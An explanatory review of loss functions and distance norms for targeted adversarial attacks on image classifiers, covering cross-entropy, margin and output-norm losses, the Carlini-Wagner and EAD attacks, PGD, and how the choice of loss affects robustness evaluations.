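# Loss functions for targeted adversarial attacks: l1, l2, cross-entropy, margin losses and penalties against detectors

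## Targeted attacks and the parts of their objective

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses the wrong label in advance. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example" and demonstrated targeted attacks by altering a set of photographs so that AlexNet, an early deep network for image recognition, labelled every one an ostrich. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

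An attacker has to search for such images, because they do not turn up by chance. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the same group added random noise so strong that the digits were hardly readable, and the classifier still got 51% of them right. Changes about a sixteenth as large, but found by optimisation, reduced accuracy to zero. The search minimises the attack's objective, a number that combines the size of the change to the image with a measure of how far the classifier's output is from the chosen label. If a detector also screens the inputs for tampering, the attacker may add a term for it.

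### The classifier and its gradient

A classifier with K classes turns an image x, a vector of n pixel values, into K raw scores z₁, …, z_K, the logits. The softmax function then converts the logits into a vector p of non-negative numbers that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The label is the class with the highest entry in p, which is also the class with the highest logit, since softmax preserves order. That entry is the usual confidence score. A high score is not a reliable sign that the label is correct, because an adversarial example can have a score close to 1.

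Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss on known examples. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels instead. Backpropagation, which computes the gradients for training, can also compute gradients with respect to the pixels. For any smooth function of the network's output, one forward and one backward pass give all n partial derivatives, one per pixel. Each is the rate at which the function changes as that pixel gets brighter.

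### Targeted against untargeted

Here y is the true class of an image x, x′ is the altered image and C(x′) is the label the classifier gives it. An untargeted attack succeeds if C(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if C(x′) = t, where t ≠ y is a target class the attacker chose in advance. Every targeted success is therefore also an untargeted one, so a good result proves more when an attack is targeted, or when a defence is tested against untargeted attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that, for this reason, papers proposing attacks tend to run targeted ones and papers proposing defences tend to run untargeted ones.

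Untargeted success can also be rather trivial when there are many classes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, worked with ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. They wanted larger errors, such as a dog classified as an aeroplane, so they needed to specify a target class.

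Untargeted attacks are easier in theory, but not always in practice. An untargeted attack typically pushes the true class down, while a targeted attack pushes another class up. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises trying both because neither is the exact inverse of the other. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) compared them on 36 defended models for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small colour photographs. A targeted attack that tried nine classes in turn beat an untargeted attack with five random restarts on 35 of the models. One CIFAR-10 model's test accuracy was 48.4% under the untargeted attack and 35.9% under the targeted one. However, the targeted attack had the advantage of nine runs against five, and on MNIST the untargeted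 attack mostly did better.

### Why the attacker needs an output loss

The attacker wants C(x′) = t, but gradient descent cannot use this condition directly. The label is constant within regions of image space and jumps at the borders between them, so its gradient inside a region is zero and does not show the direction to the border.

Suppose a classifier with three classes produces logits (4, 1, 0), and the second class is the target. The softmax probabilities are about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. If a small change to the image moves the logits to (3.9, 1.2, 0), the predicted label is still the first class, but the targeted cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the target's probability, falls from 3.07 to 2.78. A function like this, which falls as the output approaches the target class, is called an output loss, and an attacker can use its gradient to find changes to the image that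 move the output toward the target.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define the ideal replacement as a function f with f(x′) ≤ 0 exactly when C(x′) = t. They tried seven candidates, and not all of them meet this definition. One reaches zero only when the target's probability is at least 0.5, although with three or more classes a probability of 0.4 can be enough for an image to get label t.

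Cross-entropy can rank a failed targeted attack above a successful one. Suppose one altered image gives the target class probability 0.45 and another class 0.50, while a second image gives the target 0.30 and no other class more than 0.25. The first has the lower cross-entropy (0.80 against 1.20), but only the second is classified as the target. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if better values of it mean a stronger attack, and they found several published evaluations that used inconsistent losses. A better optimiser can't fix this, because even the image with the best possible loss may be a failed attack.

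### Two ways to pose the problem

The attacker has to keep two quantities small, the input distance and the output loss. The standard formulations differ in which one they constrain.

The older formulation asks for the closest image that has the target label. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to minimise the size of the change r, subject to the classifier labelling x + r as t and every pixel staying between 0 and 1. Since they could not solve this directly, they moved the label condition into the objective and minimised

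$$c\,\lVert r\rVert + L(x+r,\,t),$$

where L is the output loss, searching over the constant c until the result carried the target label. Carlini and Wagner kept the idea and moved the constant:

$$\text{minimise}\quad D(x,x') + c \cdot f(x') \quad\text{with every pixel of } x' \text{ in } [0,1],$$

where D is the input distance. A reader who goes from one paper to the other should watch for this, because a large c favours small changes in the first objective and reaching the target in the second. Carlini and Wagner's placement is now the more familiar one.

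Carlini and Wagner call the weighted sum equivalent to the original problem, in the sense that some value of c gives both the same optimum. Szegedy and colleagues claimed this only for convex losses and described their own result as an approximation, because neural networks are not convex. Their more cautious reading seems safer, since gradient descent may not find the optimum of either problem.

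The second formulation fixes the distance in advance. The attacker has a budget ε and looks for the lowest output loss among all valid images within ε of the original:

$$\text{minimise}\quad L(x',t) \quad\text{with}\quad D(x,x') \le \varepsilon .$$

The usual algorithm is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts at the original image or at a random point within the budget. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, takes a step that lowers the loss, and, if the step has left the permitted region, moves the image back to the nearest point inside it. Then it repeats. When the budget limits the largest change to any single pixel (the l-infinity distance), one iteration is

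$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x_k,t))\big),$$

with step size α, and the projection just clips each pixel to within ε of its original value and to the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues used this update with targeted cross-entropy, changing each pixel by one unit per step on the scale from 0 to 255. For a budget of 16 units they took twenty steps.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made PGD the standard tool in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They used an untargeted form that increases the loss of the true class, so their update has a plus sign where a targeted attack has a minus. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final loss values lay close together, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The experiment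 is good evidence that PGD optimises cross-entropy well on the networks they tried, but it doesn't show that cross-entropy is the right loss to optimise. Croce and Hein later named cross-entropy and PGD's fixed step size as reasons why the method can badly overestimate robustness.

### What counts as success

An attack without a distance limit should always succeed, because it can turn the image into a real member of the target class. For the first formulation, Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the mean or median distance needed over many images. Under a fixed budget, the natural measure is the share of inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Evaluations of defences often report robust accuracy instead, which is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under an untargeted attack.

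Sorting the images by the distance each one needed gives the success rate at every budget. If only the success rate at a given budget is known, finding those distances requires a new run or a search over budgets for each image.

Mean distances are misleading when some attacks fail and only the successful ones are averaged. On MNIST, one of Carlini and Wagner's seven losses needed a mean l2 distance of 4.55 for the easiest target class and only 2.93 for the hardest, but its success rates were 80% and 18%. The second average was lower because it left out the images that were hard to attack. Success rates also depend on what counts as success. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that repeated steps towards a chosen unlikely class produced misclassified images in over 99% of cases, but misclassification is a weaker result than reaching that class.

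### The two places where l1 and l2 occur

The same norms can appear at both ends of the network, and the two uses have nothing to do with each other.

Applied to the input, l1 and l2 measure the change to the image. The l1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels, and the l2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change. The term "l2 attack" refers to an attack that keeps the l2 distance small. Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack, for example, uses differences of logits in its output loss, with no l2 norm.

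An attacker can use l1 or l2 as an output loss instead of cross-entropy, to measure how far the softmax probabilities are from the vector with 1 at the target class and 0 elsewhere. In the three-class example above, that vector is (0, 1, 0), and the starting probabilities are at an l1 distance of about 1.91 and a squared l2 distance of about 1.79 from it. The attacker can pair either loss with any input distance, so a phrase such as "we used an l1 loss" is ambiguous unless the author says which vector the norm applies to.

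### A third part: the penalty term

Some defences leave the classifier as it is and add a detector, a test that accepts or rejects each input. The attacker then has to satisfy two conditions at once, since an image with the right label is useless if the detector throws it out. A common response is to extend the objective:

$$\text{minimise}\quad D(x,x') + c\,L(x',t) + \lambda\,R(x'),$$

where the penalty term R grows when the detector would reject the image, and λ sets its weight. With a fixed budget, the distance moves into the constraint and the other two terms remain. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) counts this flexibility as a key advantage of treating the attack as a general optimisation problem, because further criteria fold into the objective without a new method.

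Adding terms to the loss is convenient, but each new term can conflict with the others. Tramèr and colleagues advise attackers to avoid extra loss terms unless they are necessary. Szegedy and colleagues call their approach a "penalty function method", but their penalty is the output loss that replaces the label condition, and no detector was involved.

### Choosing the target, and what the attacker knows

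Some targets are much harder to reach than others. Carlini and Wagner distinguish a target drawn at random from the wrong classes (average case), the easiest wrong class (best case) and the hardest (worst case), finding the last two by attacking every wrong class. On CIFAR-10, their l2 attack needed a mean distance of 0.17 in the best case, 0.33 in the average case and 0.51 in the worst, so the choice of target alone changed the distance by a factor of three. With 1,000 classes, the full search takes a lot of computation, so they sampled 100 targets instead. The least likely class, to which the classifier gives the lowest probability on the original image, can stand in for the hardest target and takes less computation to find. On ImageNet, reaching it took a mean distance of 2.22, compared with 0.96 for random targets.

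Attacks also differ in what the attacker has access to. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model and its weights and can compute gradients through it. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the image on one model and tries it on another. When Szegedy and colleagues tried this with different MNIST networks, the second network misclassified from 2% to 87% of the images made for the first, depending on the pair.

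An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence, including any detector. Carlini and colleagues consider an evaluation without one to be of very limited use, because of the old principle from cryptography that a defender should not count on keeping the method secret. Running an adaptive attack does not guarantee that an evaluation is sound. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen published defences they re-examined, although nearly all of these had come with adaptive evaluations by their own authors.

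### Why defenders attack their own models

Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An attack searches for it directly. A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists at that distance, but an attack may also fail simply because the search was poor. Attacks therefore give only an upper bound on robustness, and a weak loss can make that bound too loose to be useful.

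An attack can fail because its loss doesn't lead the search to adversarial examples that exist, as happened with defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another. In its original tests, distillation cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then reached 100% on distilled networks. They also found that the optimiser Szegedy and colleagues had used, which failed on these networks with cross-entropy, succeeded with a loss based on logits.

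Croce and Hein report an even starker case. One defended CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 89.5% against an improved version of PGD with untargeted cross-entropy, but 0.5% against the same algorithm with a different loss. The second attack also had five restarts and the first had none, though restarts probably don't account for a difference of 89 percentage points. The paper that proposed the defence had reported a robust accuracy of 31.4%.

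## Measuring the change to the input: l1, l2 and l-infinity

The input distance in the attacker's objective is usually a norm of the change δ = x′ − x. Three norms are in common use:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_1=\sum_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|.$$

In a colour image each δᵢ belongs to one of a pixel's three colour values.

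Here are three changes to a four-pixel image, all with the same l2 size:

| Change | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| (0.32, 0.24, 0, 0) | 0.56 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

The change to a single pixel is the smallest of the three changes under l1 and the largest under l-infinity. The measures can differ more for larger images, since the l1 size of a change can be anywhere from 1 to √n times its l2 size, where n is the number of values in the image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the factor can reach 55.

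### Why the norms produce different changes

During the attack, the output loss pushes each pixel in the direction that brings the target class closer, and the distance term pushes it back towards its original value. The strength of the second push is the gradient of the distance:

$$\frac{\partial\lVert\delta\rVert_1}{\partial\delta_i}=\mathrm{sign}(\delta_i),\qquad \frac{\partial\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2}{\partial\delta_i}=2\delta_i,\qquad \frac{\partial\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\partial\delta_i}=\begin{cases}\mathrm{sign}(\delta_i)&\text{if } i \text{ has the largest change}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

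The gradient of the squared l2 penalty is zero for an unchanged pixel and grows with the change. Even a small gradient from the output loss therefore moves a pixel a little, so the attack makes many small changes.

An l1 penalty leads to a few large changes because it resists a change to a pixel with the same strength however small the change is. A pixel keeps its exact original value unless the output loss pushes it harder than the penalty resists, in which case it can keep changing until it reaches black or white or the output loss flattens.

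An l-infinity penalty depends only on the largest change to any pixel. The other changes can grow to that size without increasing the penalty, so they all end up equal.

A fixed budget leads to the same pattern. Suppose the output loss falls at rates of 4, 2, 1 and 0.5 per unit of change in four pixels. With an l1 budget of 0.4, the best change is (0.4, 0, 0, 0), which lowers the loss by 1.6. With an l2 budget of 0.4, it is about (0.35, 0.17, 0.09, 0.04), in proportion to the rates. With an l-infinity budget of 0.2, it is 0.2 for every pixel, which is why the PGD update for l-infinity uses only the sign of the gradient. On a real network the rates shift as the image changes, so an l1 attack changes more than one pixel, but it still tends to concentrate the change in a few.

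### Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack

The l2 attack of Carlini and Wagner minimises their weighted sum D + c·f, where D is the squared l2 distance. The output loss f is a margin loss, the largest other logit minus the target's logit, with a floor once the target's logit is the largest. The pixels must also stay between 0 and 1, but clipping them to this range can hinder the optimisation. Clipping the image after each step disrupts optimisers with momentum, which carry part of each step over into the next. Clipping inside the objective can leave a pixel far above 1 with a zero gradient, so the optimiser can't bring it back into range.

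Carlini and Wagner's answer was a change of variables. They wrote each pixel as

$$x'_i=\tfrac12\big(\tanh(w_i)+1\big)$$

and searched over w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid image and the optimiser needs no constraint. By the chain rule, the gradient for wᵢ is the gradient for the pixel times 2x′ᵢ(1 − x′ᵢ). This factor is 0.5 for a mid-grey pixel and about 0.02 for a pixel at 0.99, so nearly black and nearly white pixels respond slowly, but they never get completely stuck.

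The tanh substitution is convenient, but it doesn't produce closer images than clipping after each step. With the best output loss tested and random targets on MNIST, the mean l2 distance was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective.

### The constant c

The constant c sets the weight of the output loss relative to the distance. Suppose an attack changes a single pixel by δ, and the target class's logit starts 1 below the leading class's logit and gains 2 on it per unit of change. The attack then minimises δ² + c·max(1 − 2δ, 0), and the smallest change that succeeds is 0.5. If c is below 0.5, the minimum is at δ = c, so the change is too small and the attack fails. If c is 0.5 or more, the minimum is at δ = 0.5.

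In this example, a very large c makes the search worse, though it does not harm the optimum. With c = 100, the gradient of the output loss has magnitude 200, while that of the distance term at δ = 0.5 has magnitude 1. In an image with thousands of pixels, the first steps then follow the output loss alone and reach the target class by the steepest route, which is rarely the shortest. Carlini and Wagner call such steps overly greedy. The smallest c that succeeds keeps the two terms balanced, so gradient descent reduces both together.

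Their measurements on MNIST agree with this. They tried values of c from 0.01 to 100. Below 0.1 the attack rarely succeeded, and above 1 it always succeeded but the distance grew as c increased. For 70% of images, the smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of the best they found, and for 98% it was within 30%.

The right c differs from image to image, so the attack searches for it by binary search, lowering c after a success and raising it after a failure. When Carlini and Wagner compared losses, they used 20 rounds of 10,000 steps each with the optimiser Adam, or 200,000 steps per image. Most of these steps were a precaution, because Adam usually came within 5% of its final result after 1,000 steps.

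Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker has to round the result, and when changes are this small, rounding can undo the attack. When that happened, Carlini and Wagner restored the attack by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

### Why a plain l-infinity term oscillates

Replacing the l2 term with ‖δ‖∞ gives poor results because ‖δ‖∞ penalizes only the largest change. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499. The distance term reduces only the first change, and the output loss can increase the second. After the next step the second change is the largest, so the distance term reduces only that one while the first grows again. Gradient descent can alternate between the two indefinitely without reducing the maximum.

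Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

$$c\,f(x+\delta)+\sum_i\max(|\delta_i|-\tau,\,0).$$

(The paper prints δᵢ without the absolute value, which is needed because a pixel can get darker as well as brighter.) The penalty now acts on every change above τ at once. The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack succeeds with every change below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from the current image. It stops when it can no longer do this. Bringing the largest change down to 0.16, the paper's average for random targets on MNIST, takes about 17 reductions of τ.

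The gain over simpler methods was modest. Repeated gradient-sign steps, with a search over the budget, reached 0.19 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they averaged 0.014, compared with 0.013 for the more complex method, and they did slightly better on the easiest targets. PGD with a fixed l-infinity budget avoids the oscillation because the norm is a constraint and clipping limits each pixel separately.

### The elastic-net attack

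In 2017 there was still no strong attack designed for l1. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, proposed one that adds an l1 term to Carlini and Wagner's objective:

$$\text{minimise}\quad c\,f(x')+\beta\lVert x'-x\rVert_1+\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2\quad\text{with every pixel of }x'\text{ in }[0,1].$$

Statisticians call this mixture of l1 and squared l2 an elastic net. With β = 0 it is Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack.

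Ordinary gradient descent is bad at minimizing the added l1 term. The term's gradient jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so a pixel that should return to its original value tends to overshoot it, first on one side and then on the other. When Chen and colleagues kept the tanh substitution and raised β from 0 to 0.01, the average l1 distance on MNIST fell only from 22.46 to 22.27.

EAD therefore treats the l1 term separately. Each iteration first takes a gradient step on the other two terms, which gives an intermediate image z. It then applies a shrinkage-thresholding step to each pixel:

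$$x'_i=\begin{cases}\min(z_i-\beta,\,1)&\text{if } z_i-x_i>\beta\\ x_i&\text{if } |z_i-x_i|\le\beta\\ \max(z_i+\beta,\,0)&\text{if } z_i-x_i<-\beta.\end{cases}$$

If the intermediate value z differs from the original pixel by β or less, the pixel returns to its original value. Otherwise the change shrinks by β. With β = 0.001 and an original value of 0.5, z = 0.5008 becomes 0.5, and z = 0.503 becomes 0.502. Raising β from 0 to 0.01 cut the average l1 distance from 22.63 to 13.56, but raised the l2 distance from 1.95 to 2.40.

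The standard derivation of EAD's thresholding step gives a threshold of step size times β, but Chen and colleagues print β alone. With their initial step size of 0.01, the printed rule acts like an l1 weight a hundred times larger than the β in the objective.

EAD keeps every successful image it meets and chooses one at the end, either by the elastic-net distance or by l1 alone. For random targets, with β = 0.001, Chen and colleagues found these mean distances:

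| Attack | CIFAR-10: l1 | l2 | l-infinity | ImageNet: l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's l2 attack | 13.62 | 0.392 | 0.044 | 232.2 | 0.705 | 0.030 |
| Repeated gradient-sign steps | 33.30 | 0.680 | 0.018 | 864.2 | 2.079 | 0.010 |
| EAD, elastic-net choice | 8.18 | 0.502 | 0.097 | 69.5 | 1.563 | 0.238 |
| EAD, l1 choice | 6.07 | 0.613 | 0.170 | 40.9 | 1.598 | 0.293 |

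All four attacks succeeded every time, so their success rates don't distinguish them. Each did best in the norm it was designed for. On ImageNet, EAD's l1 distance was less than a fifth of the l2 attack's, but its largest change to any single input value was almost ten times as big.

EAD also transferred better than the l2 attack from an undefended MNIST network to a defensively distilled one. When kappa, the required lead in logits, was zero, hardly any images transferred. At larger values, EAD's success rate reached nearly 99% and the l2 attack's nearly 88%. Chen and colleagues credit the shrinkage step, which removes small changes and keeps the ones that matter most. That explanation is plausible, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because Carlini and Wagner had reported 100% for their own attack in a similar test.

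Adding EAD's images to the training data gave little protection. EAD and the l2 attack both still succeeded every time on the retrained MNIST network, and the l2 attack's mean distance rose only from 1.97 to 2.47. Training on images from both attacks raised that distance to 2.51.

### An l1 attack on a model trained for l-infinity

The MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues was the obvious place to try l1-based examples. They had made it robust by adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked images with their correct labels. These attacks changed no pixel by more than 0.3. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) describes this defence as the only one that had survived white-box attacks. Mądry's group also held a public competition to attack the model, with the same limit per pixel.

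Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped the limit on l-infinity distance and used EAD. Their images transferred to the defended model and looked little different from the originals, despite high l-infinity distances. EAD would have struggled under the original limit. On the undefended MNIST network that Chen and colleagues attacked, its largest change to any pixel averaged 0.59 with the elastic-net choice and 0.77 with the l1 choice, and even the l2 attack averaged 0.51.

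The model was trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3, so its failure on an image with a change of 0.6 doesn't refute the robustness that Mądry and colleagues had claimed. It does count against the broader claim that resisting l-infinity attacks means resisting small changes in general. Sharma and Chen concluded that l-infinity should not be the only measure of visible distortion.

### Several norms at once

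Later research supports both the objection and the warning. The CIFAR-10 budgets in *S2O* (2026), which include 8/255 for l-infinity and 12 for l1, show why. The l1 budget lets an attacker change twelve colour values from their minimum to their maximum, which the l-infinity budget forbids. The l-infinity budget lets the attacker change all 3,072 values by 8/255, which adds up to about 96 and so exceeds the l1 budget. Training against either budget therefore leaves out some of the images that the other allows.

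Attacks for l1 have also improved. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, showed that standard l1 versions of PGD neglected the limits on pixel values. The steepest l1 step puts the whole budget on one value, but no value can change by more than 1, so with a budget of 12, clipping removes at least eleven twelfths of the step. Their attack, l1-APGD, projects exactly onto the images that satisfy both the l1 budget and the pixel limits. Using it, they found that some earlier work had overestimated l1 robustness. EAD also respects the pixel limits, because its shrinkage step handles them exactly.

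In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the l1 budget fixed and capped the change to each input value. They ran three untargeted attacks on ordinary, undefended models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, 18 combinations in all. In every combination, some cap of 32/255 or lower preserved at least 95% of the attack's success. So a small l1 distance doesn't require the large, isolated changes that EAD tends to produce, at least on undefended models.

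Models trained to resist l-infinity attacks behaved differently. On two of them, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, l1-APGD lost more than 5% of its success under every cap tried, even the loosest, 64/255. This is expected if the objection to Sharma and Chen's test is right, because capping the changes makes the attack more like the l-infinity attacks these models were trained to resist. Another attack tolerated a cap on both models, but its success rate on ImageNet was only 6%, compared with 21% for l1-APGD, so its tolerance there means little.

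The attack had to enforce the cap during the search. When Shirian and colleagues ran one attack without a cap and clipped the finished image, it succeeded on 3.8% of CIFAR-10 images, 88 percentage points less than when it enforced the cap throughout. They also found cases where a tighter cap increased success, from 63.5% to 78.8% on one ImageNet model. A tighter cap can't add adversarial examples, so the less successful attack must have missed some.

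Training for l1 works against l1 attacks. With a budget of 4 on CIFAR-10, l1-APGD's success rate on correctly classified images was 96% against an ordinary network, 8.7% against an l1-trained network and 12.1% against one trained on several norms. Resisting several kinds of attack at once is harder. The usual measure is union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under all the attacks considered, which can't exceed its accuracy under the worst of them. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), a model trained for l-infinity kept 51% accuracy under l-infinity attacks and 59% under l2 attacks, but 15% under an attack that shifts pixels around. Training against the worse of the l-infinity and shifting attacks raised accuracy under the shifting attack to 54% but lowered it under l-infinity attacks to 45%. *Towards One-for-All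 Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes the gains from existing approaches to broad robustness as limited.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that current benchmarks don't cover sparse changes, and that a model robust to l2 and l-infinity attacks may be much weaker against sparse ones. They recommend reporting accuracy at every budget in each norm, because models rank differently at different budgets. When they varied the l2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved at least five places in the ranking. The choice of attack also matters. *AttackBench* (2024) compared more than 100 attack implementations and found that very few outperformed the rest, partly because many had faults that kept them from finding better solutions.

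EAD showed that l2 and l-infinity distances don't capture a distinct kind of adversarial example. However, the l1 distances it reported in 2017 are upper bounds on the smallest change needed, and someone measuring l1 robustness today would start with a newer attack.

### Norms and human perception

None of these norms measures how different two images look to people. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a norm limit "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". Moving a photograph one pixel to the left can change many values, and so be large in all three norms, though hardly anyone would notice. Chen and colleagues describe their ImageNet examples as visually indistinguishable from the originals both for EAD and for repeated gradient-sign steps, although the largest change was about thirty times bigger with EAD. Carlini and Wagner declined to say which norm is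 best and left the search for a better distance to others.

Researchers have tried to match human perception more closely with distances computed by neural networks. On ImageNet, Shirian and colleagues found that capping each change at 4/255 lowered one such distance by 68% and another by 62%, even though the l1 budget stayed the same. No people judged the images, so the result doesn't show whether the changes were harder to see.

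Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested norms between l1 and l2 by varying the exponent p from 1 to 2. For each p, they chose a budget that reduced the model's accuracy to a third of its normal value. They wanted changes that were both sparse and smooth, on the theory that such changes are harder to see, and found the best compromise at p between 1.3 and 1.5. Surprisingly, sparsity peaked near 1.3 rather than at 1. But they used a different algorithm at p = 1 than at the other values, and their paper contradicts itself on which of the two gives sparser changes, so the peak may be due more to the algorithms than to the norm.

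## Distances on the output: l1, l2 and cross-entropy

On the output side, targeted cross-entropy, output l1 and output l2 all measure how far the softmax probabilities p are from the attacker's ideal, the vector e_t with 1 at the target class t and 0 elsewhere:

$$L_{CE}=-\log p_t,\qquad L_1=\lVert p-e_t\rVert_1,\qquad L_2=\lVert p-e_t\rVert_2^2 .$$

Each loss approaches zero only as p_t approaches 1, so they all have the same ideal output. Their gradients differ in size when an image is still far from that output, and the gradient of output l2 also differs in direction.

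The gradients with respect to the logits are enough to compare them. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_j \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_j}\,\nabla_x z_j .$$

The vectors ∇ₓzⱼ depend on the network and the image, and the loss sets only the weight on each of them. A descent step pushes logits with positive weights down and those with negative weights up.

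### The three gradients

Cross-entropy is the simplest case. Written in logits, it is

$$-\log p_t=-z_t+\log\sum_i e^{z_i}.$$

The derivative of the last term with respect to zⱼ is pⱼ, and −z_t adds −1 for the target. The gradient is therefore

$$\nabla_z L_{CE}=p-e_t .$$

For output l1, the target contributes 1 − p_t to the sum and every other class contributes its own probability. Those other probabilities also add up to 1 − p_t, so the loss is just 2(1 − p_t). The derivative of softmax is ∂p_t/∂zⱼ = p_t([j = t] − pⱼ), where the bracket is 1 if j is the target and 0 otherwise. This gives

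$$\nabla_z L_1=2p_t\,(p-e_t)=2p_t\,\nabla_z L_{CE}.$$

The output l1 gradient therefore points in exactly the same direction as the cross-entropy gradient and is 2p_t times as long.

Output l2 works out differently. Let S be the sum of the squared probabilities. Then the loss is 1 − 2p_t + S, and the chain rule through softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial L_2}{\partial z_t}=-2p_t\,(1+S-2p_t),\qquad \frac{\partial L_2}{\partial z_j}=2p_j\,(p_j+p_t-S)\quad\text{for } j\neq t .$$

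The term S depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes, while the other two losses do not depend on this. With two classes, all the remaining probability is on one class, and the gradient is again a multiple of p − e_t, with the factor 4p_t(1 − p_t). With three or more classes, the gradient generally has a different direction.

Janocha and Czarnecki (2017), in *On Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks in Classification*, derived the same expressions for the two output distances while studying training. They also interpreted output l1 through the quantity 1 − p_t, which would be the probability of missing the target if the classifier sampled its label from p instead of taking the most likely class.

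### A worked example

Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and ships gives a photograph of a cat the logits (8, 2, 0), and the attacker wants the label "dog". The probabilities are about 0.9972 for cat, 0.0025 for dog and 0.0003 for ship. The gradients are:

| Loss | Value | Cat | Dog (target) | Ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.003 | 0.997 | −0.998 | 0.0003 |
| Output l1 | 1.995 | 0.0049 | −0.0049 | 0.000002 |
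| Output l2 | 1.989 | 0.0105 | −0.0098 | −0.0007 |

The entries in each row add up to zero, apart from rounding, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Output l1 and output l2 are both close to 2, their maximum, and their gradients are tiny. The output l1 gradient is about 200 times shorter than the cross-entropy gradient, since 2p_t is about 0.005. If the attacker could adjust the logits directly by plain gradient descent with a step size of 1, dog would overtake cat after four steps with cross-entropy, more than fifty with output l2 and more than a hundred with output l1.

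The signs in the ship column differ too. Descent on cross-entropy or output l1 lowers the ship logit very slightly, while descent on output l2 raises it.

### Why output l2 can raise the wrong class

Squaring makes one large error add more to the loss than several small ones with the same total. In the example, most of the output l2 loss comes from the cat's excess probability, and moving some of that probability to ship reduces the loss even though ship is also a wrong answer. By the formula above, descent raises a wrong class j whenever pⱼ + p_t is less than S. When the classifier is confident, S is close to 1, so this holds for every wrong class except the leading one.

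The effect is small here because dog is already more likely than ship, but it is larger for an unlikely target. At a confident start, the weight on the target's logit is about −4p_t and the weight on any other trailing class is about −2pⱼ, so a trailing class more than twice as likely as the target is pushed up harder than the target. If the attacker wants "ship" from the same cat photograph, the output l2 gradient is about (0.0062, −0.0049, −0.0013), and the first step pushes dog's logit up almost four times as hard as ship's. An attack targeting the least likely of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would begin much like an untargeted one. Once a wrong class has gained enough probability, its weight changes sign and the attack pushes it back down. But under a fixed distance budget, raising the wrong classes first may use up steps that the attack needs.

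Output l2 can be useful later in the attack because it takes some account of the most probable other class. Suppose the target has reached a probability of 0.4. If one other class has the remaining 0.6, the attack has not yet succeeded, but if two other classes have 0.3 each, it has. Cross-entropy and output l1 give both cases the same value because they depend only on p_t. Output l2 gives 0.72 for the failure and 0.54 for the success.

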